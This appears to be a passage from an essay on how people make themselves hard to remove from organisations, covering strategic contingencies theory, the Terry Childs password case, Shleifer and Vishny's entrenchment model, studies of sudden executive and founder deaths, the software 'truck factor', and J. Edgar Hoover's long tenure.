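David Hickson and four colleagues combined these ideas in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). Their theory concerns departments, and says that a department becomes powerful when it meets three conditions together:

- It copes with uncertainty, so that other departments can carry on despite events they can't predict.
- Others can't easily take over its work, which they called low substitutability.
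- It is central. Its work connects with that of many other departments (pervasiveness), and the organisation's output suffers quickly and badly if it stops (immediacy).

Suppose a brewery's bottling line jams at unpredictable times, and one fitter can clear it in ten minutes. He gains power by coping with this uncertainty, while a clerk who only records the jams gains none. But if the manufacturer can talk any worker through the repair by telephone, the fitter is easy to replace. And if the warehouse holds three weeks' supply of bottled beer, the brewery can wait for someone else to come.

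The theory also helps explain why the tobacco workers got rid of the blueprints. Hickson and his colleagues pointed out that turning a task into a routine makes it easier for others to take over. A department that writes down its methods may serve the organisation better but lose power.

Hinings, Hickson and two colleagues tested the theory in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). They compared the engineering, marketing, production and accounting departments of seven breweries, 28 departments in all. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure each department's power and how far it met the conditions. Coping with uncertainty had the strongest link with power, but it was not enough to put a department at the top. The most powerful departments also scored high on immediacy and were hard to replace, while pervasiveness mattered least.

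The results support the claim that the conditions work in combination, though 28 departments in one industry are a small sample. Part of the evidence was managers' opinions about which departments had influence, and a manager who thinks production is powerful may be inclined to call its work vital too. Like Weber's apparatus, a department is much safer from removal than any one person in it, so substitutability matters a great deal for an individual.

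### Terry Childs and the use of force

By that measure, Terry Childs should have been exceptionally powerful, because he alone held the passwords to San Francisco's network. Courthouse News quotes the appeal court's finding that, after reassigning him in July 2008, the city could neither appoint a new administrator nor remove Childs's access. Shaw Law Group's *Court of Appeal* (2013) adds that a power cut would have erased the passwords from the network, so the city also had to worry about an accident.

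The brewery results suggest one reason he had less power than this implies. His work was pervasive and nobody could take it over, but it lacked immediacy because the network kept running during the twelve-day lockout, which gave the city time to look for another way in. In the tobacco factories, a breakdown immediately stopped production on that machine.

Childs also depended heavily on the city's goodwill. According to Computerwoche's *Accused rogue admin Terry Childs makes his case*, he was under arrest by 12 July, three days after he first refused to give up the passwords, and was still in jail seven months later. He was in custody when he gave the passwords to the mayor on 21 July. Although the city needed the passwords, Emerson's second equation now mattered far more than the first, because Childs needed the authorities to release him.

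Emerson's account of authority explains why the city could use force with so little resistance. He described authority as power that the rest of a group supports, within limits. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors accept this as part of the dean's job. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, they would side with the professor. Childs's control of the network had no such backing. His managers had let it develop, but they had never agreed that he could refuse them the passwords, and no union or group of colleagues was ready to stop work for him. He had also lost much of his standing before the dispute began. Fenwick & West's *Employee's criminal conviction affirmed for denying employer's access to its computer network* reports that a background check had revealed a felony conviction he left out of his job application.

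The maintenance workers had no official right to their power either, but their use of it was much harder to punish. Childs openly refused a direct request, which was itself a crime. A deliberately slow repair looks like a difficult one, and a manager who suspected a worker of stalling would have had to prove it without knowing how the machine worked.

ABA Journal's *Password-hoarding computer engineer was properly convicted, appeals court says* reports that Childs had already served his four-year sentence when his appeal failed in October 2013. The California Court of Appeal also upheld an order that he pay the city more than $1.4 million. Childs accepted that he might owe $380,000 for the lockout itself, but the judges rejected his argument that the $1.1 million the city then spent on new security had nothing to do with his crime. In principle, such an order makes the person who raised the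 cost of removing him pay that cost, although few salaried engineers could afford this much.

So sole access protected Childs for less than two weeks. Because nobody recognised his right to it, the city treated his refusal as a crime and had no reason to negotiate as it might have with a union. One case can't show how often this happens, and court records make force look more common than it is, because an employer who quietly gives an engineer a raise in exchange for the passwords never goes to court.

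Force also worked because Childs was withholding a password, which he could hand over in a minute and anyone could then use. The tobacco workers' knowledge would have been much harder to extract. The police could have arrested every maintenance worker in the factory, but the machines would have stayed broken until somebody else learned to repair them.

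## Managers who tie the firm's assets to themselves

The maintenance workers in the tobacco factories protected themselves by keeping everyone else ignorant. A senior manager can get similar protection in full view of the board, by spending the firm's money on assets that he runs better than a successor would. Suppose an airline's chief executive made his career in cargo and now buys thirty freighters. The directors know what he bought and what it cost, but they now have more to lose by replacing him with somebody who knows only the passenger business.

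Shleifer and Vishny used the term manager-specific investment for spending the firm's money on assets that are worth more under the present manager than under any successor. Earlier economists had mostly worried about underinvestment, since a supplier who builds a factory to serve a single customer is at that customer's mercy afterwards. Shleifer and Vishny argued that managers invest too much in assets tied to themselves because the money belongs to the shareholders.

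### Why a rational board keeps him

In their model, the manager invests first. The board doesn't interfere, either because it knows too little to judge the project or because it likes his general strategy. It decides afterwards whether to keep him and how much to pay him. By then the firm has already spent the money, so a rational board ignores the cost and considers whether he or a replacement would earn more from the assets the firm now owns.

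Let I be the amount invested and p the cost of each unit. B(I) is the profit the investment brings in over the years, per unit of managerial ability and before subtracting its cost. B rises with I, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The incumbent's ability to run these assets is a, and the successor's is s. Before the manager's pay, the firm is worth

a·B(I) − p·I

under the incumbent and

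s·B(I + J) − p·(I + J)

under a successor, who can add further investment J. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the incumbent runs these assets better, so a is greater than s. They also assume that the firm can't resell the assets, so J can't be negative. A less able successor has no reason to add to an investment that is already large enough for the incumbent, so J is zero. The difference between the two values is then

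gap = (a − s)·B(I).

The cost, p·I, cancels out because the firm bears it either way. The gap therefore widens with every unit the manager buys, including units that lose money.

The manager's pay is a function f of this gap. It rises as the gap widens, but by less than the gap does. Pay here includes company aircraft, gifts to his favourite charities and any pet projects the board knowingly tolerates. If the firm would earn more than C extra under a successor, the board fires him and his pay is zero, so C measures the board's leniency. The board can use the profits of similar firms as a benchmark, so it doesn't need a particular successor in mind.

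The manager owns a fraction θ of the shares, so he cares about θ times the firm's value after his pay, plus the pay itself. His best choice of I satisfies the first-order condition

θ[a·B′(I) − p] + (1 − θ)·f′·(a − s)·B′(I) = 0.

B′(I) is the profit per unit of ability that the last unit of investment adds, and f′ is the fraction of any increase in the gap that goes into his pay. The first term is his gain or loss as a shareholder from that last unit. The second is the extra pay it brings him, minus the part of it he bears as an owner. Shareholders would want him to stop where a·B′(I) = p, which makes the first term zero. The second term is still positive there, so he keeps investing until the loss on his shares cancels the gain in pay.

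### A worked example

Suppose B(I) = 2√I, so that B′(I) = 1/√I. The incumbent's ability is 1.2, the successor's is 1.0, and each unit of investment costs 1. The incumbent owns a tenth of the shares, and his pay rises by half of any increase in the gap.

The value of the firm is highest where 1.2/√I = 1, which gives I = 1.44. The manager's own condition is

0.1(1.2/√I − 1) + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2/√I = 0,

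so √I = 2.1 and I = 4.41. With a vigilant board (C = 0), his pay is half the gap.

| | Best for the firm's value | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1.44 | 4.41 |
| Profit under the incumbent, before the cost of investing | 2.88 | 5.04 |
| Profit under the successor, before the cost of investing | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| Gap | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Manager's pay | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Firm's value under the incumbent, before pay | 1.44 | 0.63 |

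The manager has wiped out more than half of the firm's value, yet the board is right to keep him. With him, the firm earns 5.04 and keeps 4.62 after paying him 0.42, while under the successor it would earn only 4.20. The board would have done better to appoint the less able manager at the start and let him invest a single unit, since the firm would then have been worth 1.00.

His pay rises by 0.18, but his own shares lose 0.099 in value. He ends up 0.081 better off, while the other shareholders lose 0.891, eleven times his gain. Shleifer and Vishny stress that a manager's whole pay may be small next to the value of a large firm, but the investments he makes to increase his pay can be enormous.

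The result depends heavily on how much of the firm the manager owns. With a fifth of the shares, he would invest 2.56 and the firm would be worth 1.28. With a twentieth, he would invest 9.61 and the firm's value would be negative, although the board or a hostile bidder would probably step in long before that. The result depends just as much on whether the firm can resell the assets. If it could sell them for what it paid, the gap would stay at 0.44 however many he had bought, because a successor would sell the surplus. For the same reason, hiring extra workers does little to entrench a manager when a successor can dismiss them.

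### Confusing files and unfinished projects

The model also applies to people who control much smaller budgets. The secretary whose files nobody else can follow, for example, sets them up during paid hours. She lowers s, the successor's ability, instead of raising I, which can cost far less than buying railways or freighters. In the worked example, cutting s from 1.0 to 0.8 would widen the gap to 0.96 without any extra investment. The firm would be worth as much as before for as long as the incumbent stayed, so the employer would see no sign of the problem in the accounts.

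Shleifer and Vishny also describe a plant manager who tells head office little about how his plant runs, or who starts one project after another so that there is always an unfinished one that nobody else could finish. Suppose a production line will be worth $12 million when it runs and nothing until then. The firm has spent $8 million on it, and the manager needs another $2 million to finish. A newcomer would need $5 million, because he would first have to work out the design. Removing the manager now would cost the firm $3 million more than removing him once the line is running, so he has reason to start the next project before he finishes this one.

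A chief executive whose skills no longer suit the firm can't protect his job by investing more in the existing business, because that would only make a successor more attractive. Shleifer and Vishny describe a marketing specialist whose company loses its technological lead and now needs somebody to cut costs. He can buy a firm with well-known brands, where marketing still matters. Even if others could run it better, the purchase helps him if he compares less badly with possible successors than he did before. He may overpay for that, since the shareholders supply the money. When he sells a division, it is usually one that other managers could run better, so they will pay more for it. Shleifer and Vishny used this difference to explain why share prices often fall when firms announce acquisitions but almost always rise when they sell businesses.

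A manager can also entrench himself without spending more than he should. In *Discouraging Rivals*, Stiglitz and Edlin argued that managers who want higher pay distort the form of investment as well as its level. For example, a head of logistics might choose between two warehouse systems at the same price, one that any competitor's staff would recognise and one built around his own methods. A board that checks only whether he kept to his budget would not notice if he chose the second.

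### Promises that people trust because of the manager

Some of a firm's most valuable assets are implicit contracts, unwritten promises that others trust because of the person who made them. The head of an architecture practice might tell her best designer that he will be a partner in three years if he turns down other offers. He believes her because she knows his work and has kept such promises before. If she leaves, he has little reason to expect her successor to keep the promise, and he may leave too.

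A written contract would bind the firm whoever ran it. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that managers therefore have a reason to leave promises unwritten, even when writing them down would cost nothing. Managers may also promise too much, since the firm pays for the loyalty those promises earn while the manager benefits from it. A board can more easily control written terms that protect the manager, such as a loan that falls due if he leaves, because it sees and approves them.

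Their example is Steve Ross, the chief executive of Warner. His friend, the film director Steven Spielberg, threatened to stop making his highly profitable films with Warner if Ross left. Ross was then among the highest-paid chief executives in the United States. They mention the case only briefly, and Ross may have earned so much for other reasons, but it shows how a friendship can become part of the removal cost. In the four-part removal condition, this cost belongs under S, supporters. The case also helps explain why shareholders might gain from an executive's death but lose by firing him, since a fired executive can take these relationships elsewhere.

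Research on suppliers gives this idea some support. *CEO Turnovers and Disruptions in Customer–Supplier Relationships* (2017) found that suppliers lost substantial sales when a major customer replaced its chief executive, and lost more when the departing one was more likely to have been entrenched. But most of the loss came from the successor selling off parts of the business, so the suppliers seem to have been hurt more by the end of the old chief executive's investments than by broken promises. Even so, a supplier who expects such losses has good reason to want the incumbent to stay.

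### Is it entrenchment or just good management?

In the worked example, the investments that raise the firm's value also entrench the manager. The first 1.44 units of investment bring the firm's value to its maximum and create a gap of 0.48. Investing beyond that point adds another 0.36. A board that saw only the final gap of 0.84 could not tell how much of it came from overinvestment. Boards may even reject good projects because the projects would give the manager bargaining power that he can't credibly promise not to use.

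Managers may also put the firm's money into railways because they enjoy running them. Shleifer and Vishny replied that a chief executive can't do whatever he likes merely because of his position, and first has to gain power by making himself valuable. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, because any project a manager chooses could be one he likes.

*Empire-Building or Bridge-Building?* (Xuan, 2009) found that new chief executives gave significantly more capital to the divisions where they had not worked than to those where they had made their careers. The pattern was stronger where the new chief executive had less authority or the other divisions had more bargaining power, which suggests that the chief executives were trying to win those divisions' cooperation. Chief executives who wanted to entrench themselves might be expected to favour their old divisions, so the finding counts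 against the simplest version of the railway story, at least early in a chief executive's tenure, although winning over possible opponents can also make someone harder to remove.

Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, questioned whether managers overinvest at all. They argued that investment also means more work for the manager, so a lazy one may invest too little. Stronger financial incentives should make an empire-builder invest less and a lazy manager invest more, improving the firm's performance in both cases. In the worked example, which fits the empire-builder case, doubling the manager's ownership share cuts investment from 4.41 to 2.56 and doubles the firm's value. In data on large, medium-sized and small listed American companies from 1993 to 1997, both investment and performance rose with executives' incentives, and Aggarwal and Samwick concluded that overinvestment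 had no support. This is strong evidence that listed firms do not normally overinvest, but an average can hide a minority of managers who do so because they fear for their jobs.

*Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) found that among 371 large American firms in 1980, market value relative to assets first rose with the board's shareholding, then fell, and finally rose slightly. The model explains why a larger stake might make managers more careful with shareholders' money, but not why value falls in the middle range. One possible reason is that shares also carry votes, which help a manager resist removal.

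### What successors sell

If managers hold on to bad investments, we would expect their successors to sell those investments. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that firms were more likely to sell an unprofitable acquisition when their management changed. The increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had resigned or apparently retired at 65, so boards firing people for bad acquisitions and then reversing them does not fully explain it. However, the sample included only ten sales that followed a change of chief executive.

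Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, repeated the test with 5,420 chief executives at 2,991 firms. After the chief executive who had set up a business unit left the post, the yearly chance that the firm would sell or close the unit rose by about 7 percentage points if it was among the worst-performing tenth, but hardly rose for other units. Successors were less likely to sell or close these weak units if the old chief executive stayed on as chairman.

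They also found that firms invested less in a chief executive's first three years than later. The difference was 6 to 8 percentage points of the firm's existing capital, compared with a median investment rate of 24%. Judging by share prices, acquisitions made later in a chief executive's tenure were worse. The growth in investment was more closely related to the share of directors appointed during the chief executive's tenure than to the length of that tenure.

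These findings support the claim that managers waste money on investments they then refuse to give up, but give less support to the idea that special skill protects those managers. If skill were the main reason, a successor should also sell profitable units that didn't suit him, and should sell fewer when his experience already matched the firm. Pan and colleagues found neither. The chief executives they studied seem to have relied more on friendly directors, which in the model means a larger C. Shleifer and Vishny noted that managers can influence C, for example through the choice of outside directors, but left this out of their analysis.

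### Managers who stay without any special skill

Casamatta and Guembel (2007), in *Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment and Strategic Inertia*, explained how a chief executive could be costly to replace even if a successor would run his strategy equally well. A long-term strategy affects profits for years, and people judge the manager who chose it by the results. If the strategy starts badly, he is eager for it to succeed because success would restore his reputation. A successor has less at stake, since people will give much of the credit or blame to the manager who chose the strategy.

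Suppose a manager will make the necessary effort only for a reward worth 10. Rescuing his reputation is worth 6 to the incumbent, so a bonus of 4 is enough. A replacement's reputation would gain only 2, so the firm would have to offer him a bonus of 8. Firing the incumbent therefore costs the firm an extra 4 in pay, even though the two managers are equally able.

The incumbent's motivation becomes a problem if the firm wants to change strategy, because he would look better if the new strategy failed and people concluded that his own had been right. In the model, a firm that changes its strategy therefore always replaces its manager too. It may put off both changes even when it knows that another strategy would probably earn more.

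Casamatta and Guembel illustrate this with the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Jürgen Schrempp merged Daimler with Chrysler in 1998 and bought stakes in Mitsubishi and Hyundai in 2000, hoping to create the world's leading transport company. The results were poor for years, yet the board renewed his mandate in early 2005. A few months later it decided to replace him with Dieter Zetsche and abandon the worldwide strategy. The timing fits the theory, but Casamatta and Guembel accept that the board may also have chosen Zetsche for his record of cutting costs at Chrysler. They argue that Zetsche's record can't explain why Schrempp lasted so long, though a board that disliked admitting its mistake might have waited just as long.

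Boards can also make a successor look worse by failing to prepare one. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, report that more than 40% of American public companies have no succession plan. They estimate that having one cuts the cost of replacing a chief executive by up to a third and makes the board's first assessment of an internal successor 25% more accurate. In the Shleifer–Vishny example, raising the successor's ability from 1.0 to 1.1 would lower the manager's chosen investment from 4.41 to 2.72 and nearly double the firm's value, to 1.24.

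Adopting a plan had no visible effect on profits, but boards behaved as if it cost 4% of the firm's assets. Celentano and Mello attribute this reluctance to burdens on the directors themselves, including unpaid work and the risk that the chief executive will take the plan as a sign of distrust and retaliate. Like Taylor's estimate of the cost of a firing, the 4% figure may also partly reflect neglect.

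## How much organisations lose when a key person goes

A board without a succession plan can only guess what it would lose if its chief executive left. The guess may be far too high, and the chief executive has little reason to correct it. Economists have tried to find out how often people are as irreplaceable as they seem by studying organisations that lost someone without warning.

### Why researchers study sudden deaths

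Ordinary departures are poor evidence of how much an organisation loses when a key person goes, because somebody chose them. Boards fire chief executives when results are bad, and able people leave firms they expect to fail. If the firm then does worse, the departure may have caused the decline or resulted from it.

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) estimates that replacing a founder improved the performance of American startups with venture capital. Startups that replaced a founder still tended to do worse than those that didn't, probably because investors mostly replaced founders at startups that were already in trouble. To separate the effect of replacement from the effect of existing trouble, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. These laws affect how easily a startup can hire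 an outside executive, whatever condition the startup is in.

The timing of a fatal car accident or stroke doesn't depend on the firm's needs, so researchers can measure the effect of a sudden death by comparing a firm that suffers one with a similar firm that doesn't. If sales fall from 100 to 90 at the first firm and from 100 to 97 at the second, the death accounts for 7 of the first firm's fall of 10.

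A dead incumbent can't retaliate, and the firm needs no hearing to replace him, so H and most of L drop out of the removal condition. The firm still loses W, the work that stops or suffers, but it may gain G from a better successor. The studies therefore measure something close to W − G, and a result near zero can mean that W and G were both small or that they cancelled out. A sudden death also harms the firm more than an orderly retirement, because the incumbent can't train a successor or answer questions afterwards.

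### Chief executives of listed companies

If investors expect a firm to earn less without its chief executive, its share price should fall when they learn of his death. *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) tested this on 53 deaths of senior executives. On average, share prices hardly changed between the death and the obituary. But individual prices moved more than usual, so investors did care about particular deaths. *To Be or Not To Be* (Etebari, Horrigan and Landwehr, 1987) found that share prices fell after chief executives' deaths, though the fall seemed to last only one day.

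The early samples were too small to show which executives mattered. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) covers 449 chief executives of listed American firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After adjusting for movements in the overall market, share prices fell by an average of 1.02% over the four days around the announcement of a sudden death, too small a change to distinguish from chance. But they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of these cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth.

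| Chief executive or firm | Average change in share price over four days |
|---|---|
| Under 59 | −3.38% |
| Over 65 | +4.39% |
| Young founder | −5.92% |
| Old founder | +7.04% |
| Smallest third of firms | −6.7% |
| Largest third of firms | +1.6% |
| Listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Listed for longer | +0.7% |

Firms whose share price initially reacted worst failed over the next three years 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, while those whose price reacted best failed 5.7 points less often. Average profitability did not change significantly, because gains at some firms offset losses at others. The groups in the table are small, though, and age, firm size and the other characteristics together explain only a small part of the variation. A board therefore learns little about whether it could do without its chief executive from the fact that he is 68 and runs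 a large firm.

Investors may also have come to see chief executives as more important. *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs* examined 240 sudden deaths between 1950 and 2009 and found that share price reactions, whether up or down, grew markedly larger over that period. This is evidence about investors' beliefs, which the growing fame of chief executives may have influenced.

### What a rising share price means

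According to *What death can tell*, the share price reaction to an executive's sudden death reflects what investors thought he contributed, net of his pay, compared with his expected replacement. If investors value a firm at 100 under its present chief executive and expect it to be worth 108 under a successor, minus 3 for the disruption, the firm's value rises by 5 when the chief executive dies.

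The board may have kept him because the directors wrongly thought he was good at the job. Or they may have known he was bad but expected to lose 10 by firing him, perhaps through a lawsuit and a fight with shareholders loyal to him. His death spares them most of that loss. The value rises by the same 5 in both cases, so to tell a misjudged manager from an entrenched one, a researcher would need other evidence, such as who controlled the votes and whether any director had tried to remove him.

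Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be more entrenched, which could explain the 7% rise when old founders died. A founder with a large block of votes can keep a post long after shareholders want someone else. But some old founders may have stayed only because nobody on the board had noticed their decline.

A fall in the share price when a manager dies doesn't rule out entrenchment either. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager who wastes money on assets that only he runs well also leaves the firm worth less at his death.

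### Chief executives in hospital

When a chief executive dies, the effect of losing them is mixed with the effect of their replacement. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) separates the two by studying hospital stays, after which the same person usually returns to work. It matches hospital records to 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012, and compares each firm's results in years when its chief executive was more or less available.

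A 10-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. That is a lot for ten days, but people are often off work for much longer than they are in hospital. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39 days that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

A failing business might also make its chief executive ill. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only illnesses that medical research doesn't attribute to stress. They also ran it on the deadliest diseases, for which hardly anyone would postpone treatment until a quiet month. The results were similar. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large as for chief executives.

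The losses were larger at family firms and at firms with no board, where power is concentrated in fewer hands. A firm that can't cope without its chief executive for a few weeks may still cope with a permanent change, because it can then appoint somebody with full authority to decide. Firms were more likely to change their chief executive after he or she had been in hospital. Some of those executives may have chosen to leave, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people are safe in their posts because their absence hurts the firm.

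### Founders of young firms

The largest losses in this research follow the deaths of founders. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) used Norwegian records of 16,127 firms whose founder initially owned a majority of the shares. The founders of 205 of these firms died before the end of 2010. The study matched each of the 205 to a firm started in the same year by a similar founder who survived.

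The founder's death lowered the firm's chance of survival by about 25% and doubled its chance of bankruptcy. Becker and Hvide had expected the firms to recover after the upheaval, but they saw no sign of recovery four or five years later. The losses were smaller in firms more than seven years old when the founder died, and they found none in the largest fifth of firms, possibly because those firms differed so much from one another.

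To check whether any abrupt change at the top would do this much damage, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who hadn't. The founders' deaths did much more harm.

The same researchers later repeated the research with nearly 1,500 deaths. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022) reports that the main effect on small startups was closure, while larger ones mainly stopped growing and lost about 60% of their sales on average. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the effect was weaker when the founder had only provided money and did not work in the firm. This suggests that the harm came from losing the founder's work or contacts, and not only from losing an owner.

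An earlier version of the study found that sales fell by 60% but employment by only 17%, according to the University of Warwick. Becker and Hvide think the gap may arise because a founder makes the other employees more productive. For example, if the founder of a furniture firm wins all its orders, the firm may still employ six carpenters after her death but have too little work for them.

The Norwegian firms were at most 13 years old and usually tiny, whereas a founder over 65 at a listed company has often had decades to hire people who can take over. This difference may explain why American share prices rose when old founders died. The deaths of young founders caused losses at listed companies too.

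### Ordinary employees

Founders and chief executives are a small minority of workers. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths of ordinary employees and managers in firms with 3 to 30 full-time workers. It included only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where no worker had died.

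In the year after an employee died, firms had on average 0.34 fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. From the third year the difference was indistinguishable from zero, so firms did eventually replace the people they lost.

The records did not include firms' revenues, so Jäger and colleagues inferred the cost of replacing a worker from the pay of the coworkers who remained. A firm that could immediately hire an equally good replacement would have no reason to pay them more. Their pay rose by about €187 each in the first year, or 0.7%, and they became slightly more likely to stay. If they had been paid more only because the job had become less pleasant without their coworker, more of them should have left.

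The pay increase was larger for colleagues in the same broad occupation, who could take over more of the dead person's work. But when a manager died, pay tended to fall among workers in other occupations, though this estimate is imprecise. For instance, a bakery that loses one of its two bakers needs the other more, but if it loses the person who plans production and orders supplies, the drivers may have less to deliver.

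Jäger and colleagues then built a model of hiring to estimate how much replacing a worker would have to cost for firms to raise pay by this much. Their estimates ranged from 65% to 278% of the worker's annual salary, or roughly €21,000 to €88,000 for the average worker who died, who earned €31,753. Surveys usually find that firms spend about one month's pay on recruitment and training. The model's higher estimates include costs that such surveys miss, such as paying colleagues more to stay, but they also depend on its assumptions. The 65% figure allows for the possibility that some colleagues earned more because they worked longer hours.

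So W alone gives even an ordinary worker some protection. An employer who would gain €5,000 by replacing a mediocre bookkeeper may sensibly keep him, even though he has done nothing to make himself hard to replace.

### Star scientists

Science has no single employer whose profits would measure a loss, so *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) looked at people who had written papers with any of 112 leading academics who died early and unexpectedly. After the death, these co-authors published 5 to 8% less, with papers in better journals given more weight, and the decline lasted.

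The collaborators seem to have suffered because they lost a source of ideas, rather than because they needed time to replace the star's labour. MIT News reported that projects already under way were not affected and that the decline began only several years later. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the loss depended more on how close the collaborators' subjects were to the star's than on whether they worked nearby or knew the star well.

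The loss to collaborators is not necessarily a loss to science. Azoulay and colleagues later compared the research fields of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose stars survived. After a star died, former collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published more. Many of these newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

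Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the field's leaders while the star was alive. The star may not have meant to discourage them, since a crowded field or reviewers who share the star's views can put newcomers off. But a field can seem to depend on one person partly because that person's presence discourages the people who would replace them.

### The truck factor

Programmers describe a project's dependence on key people with the term "truck factor", the number of developers a truck would have to hit before the project stalled. A project with a truck factor of 1 relies on one person.

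In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and three colleagues used public project histories to estimate the truck factor of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each file, they gave developers credit for creating it and for each later change they made, and reduced that credit when other people changed it. Developers with enough credit counted as the file's authors. A program then removed developers one at a time, starting with the one who had the most files, until more than half of the files had no author.

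For example, in a project of ten files, Ana might be the only author of four, Ben of three and Carla of three. Removing Ana leaves four files without an author. Removing Ben as well leaves seven, so the truck factor is 2.

In 65% of the projects, the truck factor was 1 or 2. Avelino and his colleagues asked developers about these results. The developers at least partly agreed with the choice of main authors in 84% of the usable answers, but with the truck factor in only 53%. It is easier to identify who wrote the code than to tell whether anyone else could maintain it. A new maintainer may need only a few hours a month to look after clear, well-documented code, whoever wrote it.

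Avelino and other colleagues later studied what happens when key developers leave, in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019). Of 1,932 popular projects, 315 lost all the developers who made up their truck factor. New developers took over 128 of these, or 41%. The 59% that were not taken over may overstate the harm, because developers often choose to leave when a project is finished or its users have moved on.

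### Rare skill, unwritten knowledge and deliberate dependence

Losing a key person can do an organisation the same damage for three different reasons. A hospital that loses its only heart surgeon lacks a skill that takes years to learn. A school whose caretaker dies may have to work out which valve drains the boiler because he never wrote it down. The tobacco factories would have struggled without their maintenance workers partly because those men had made the blueprints disappear.

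How long the loss lasts gives some indication of which reason applies. If the knowledge was merely unwritten, the organisation should recover as the successor works things out, and the German firms did fill the gap within about three years. Founders' firms did not recover, which fits rare talent better. But a lasting loss does not prove rare skill, because a firm that loses its customers during six months of confusion may never get them back, even if the successor is just as able.

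It is harder to detect whether someone deliberately made an organisation depend on them. Death records don't show whether the person had refused to train a deputy, and a list of changes to a program doesn't show why one developer made them all. Someone with a rare skill can also hide knowledge, and the organisation then loses both when that person goes.

Surveys of knowledge hiding come closest to measuring intent. In *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (2012), Connelly and her colleagues found that people withhold what they know in three ways. Some give a reason for not sharing it, some play dumb, and some evade the request, for example by promising to send a file later and never doing so. All three were more common when people distrusted the colleague who asked.

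But these surveys don't show how much organisations lose. An employee who hides a useful spreadsheet from a rival counts as hiding knowledge even if three other people have a copy. The surveys also miss people who hoard knowledge nobody has thought to ask for. Most of them ask employees about their own behaviour and their feelings towards colleagues at the same time, so distrust may be a result of hiding as well as a cause. Meta-analyses, which pool many surveys, can estimate such correlations more precisely but can't fix that problem. To measure the loss when someone has deliberately made an organisation depend on them, researchers would need to follow people who had refused to share knowledge and see what happened when they left. None of the studies of sudden deaths did this.

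### Which posts show the largest losses

Losses are largest when a young firm loses a founder who still works there, and chief executives of small or newly listed companies also tend to be hard to replace. In both cases, one person often makes most of the important decisions, and there has been little time to train anyone else. Organisations lose less, but still lose something, when senior managers below the chief executive or ordinary employees leave. The studies measured different things (sales, profits, pay and share prices), so their percentages can't be compared directly.

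At large, long-established companies, shareholders lost little on average when a chief executive died, and they often gained if he was old and had long held the post. Long tenure is therefore weak evidence that an organisation needs someone. The FBI carried on after J. Edgar Hoover died in 1972, aged 77, though he had been in charge of the bureau for 48 years.

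## How J. Edgar Hoover stayed in office for 48 years

Hoover became acting director of the Bureau of Investigation, the FBI's forerunner, in May 1924, when he was 29. The appointment became permanent that December, and he held the post until his death in May 1972. Eight presidents, from Calvin Coolidge to Richard Nixon, could have replaced him. The best-known explanation for why none did is that he blackmailed politicians with secrets he had collected. In the removal condition, blackmail would count as H, the harm a departing incumbent can do. But Hoover was also famous, had friends in Congress and had long done favours for presidents.

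### A post without legal protection

The legal part of the removal cost, L, was small. Hoover had no fixed term, and a president could dismiss him at will. Federal employees also had to retire at 70, an age he would reach in January 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's *Executive Order 11154* (1964) exempted him from that rule indefinitely. After 70, Hoover stayed only because a president had chosen to keep him, and any later president could have revoked the order without accusing him of anything.

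Johnson told Hoover the same day, in his *Remarks Honoring J. Edgar Hoover on His 40th Anniversary as Director* (1964), that "the Nation cannot afford to lose you". He called Hoover a hero to millions and said they had been close friends for almost 30 years and neighbours for 19. People exaggerate at anniversaries, so the speech is poor evidence that the FBI needed Hoover. It is better evidence of Hoover's popularity, because Johnson made the announcement in an election year, in front of congressional leaders from both parties, and evidently expected them to approve.

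### Reputation and allies

The historian Beverly Gage (2012), in *Deep Throat, Watergate, and the Bureaucratic Politics of the FBI*, explains Hoover's strength with a theory that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed from the history of American agencies between 1862 and 1928. Carpenter asked how some agencies gain bureaucratic autonomy, which means that politicians defer to them even when they would prefer something else. He found that successful agencies did three things:

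1. They built networks of supporters inside and outside politics.
2. They acquired a reputation for efficiency, professionalism and independent expertise.
3. They produced results that seemed to justify the reputation.

For example, a food-safety agency may want to ban a dye that the minister would rather leave on sale. If doctors, newspapers and half of parliament trust the agency, the minister may give way to avoid explaining to them why he overruled it. In Carpenter's theory, this can happen even if the agency is wrong about the dye, because its influence depends on whether people believe in its reputation.

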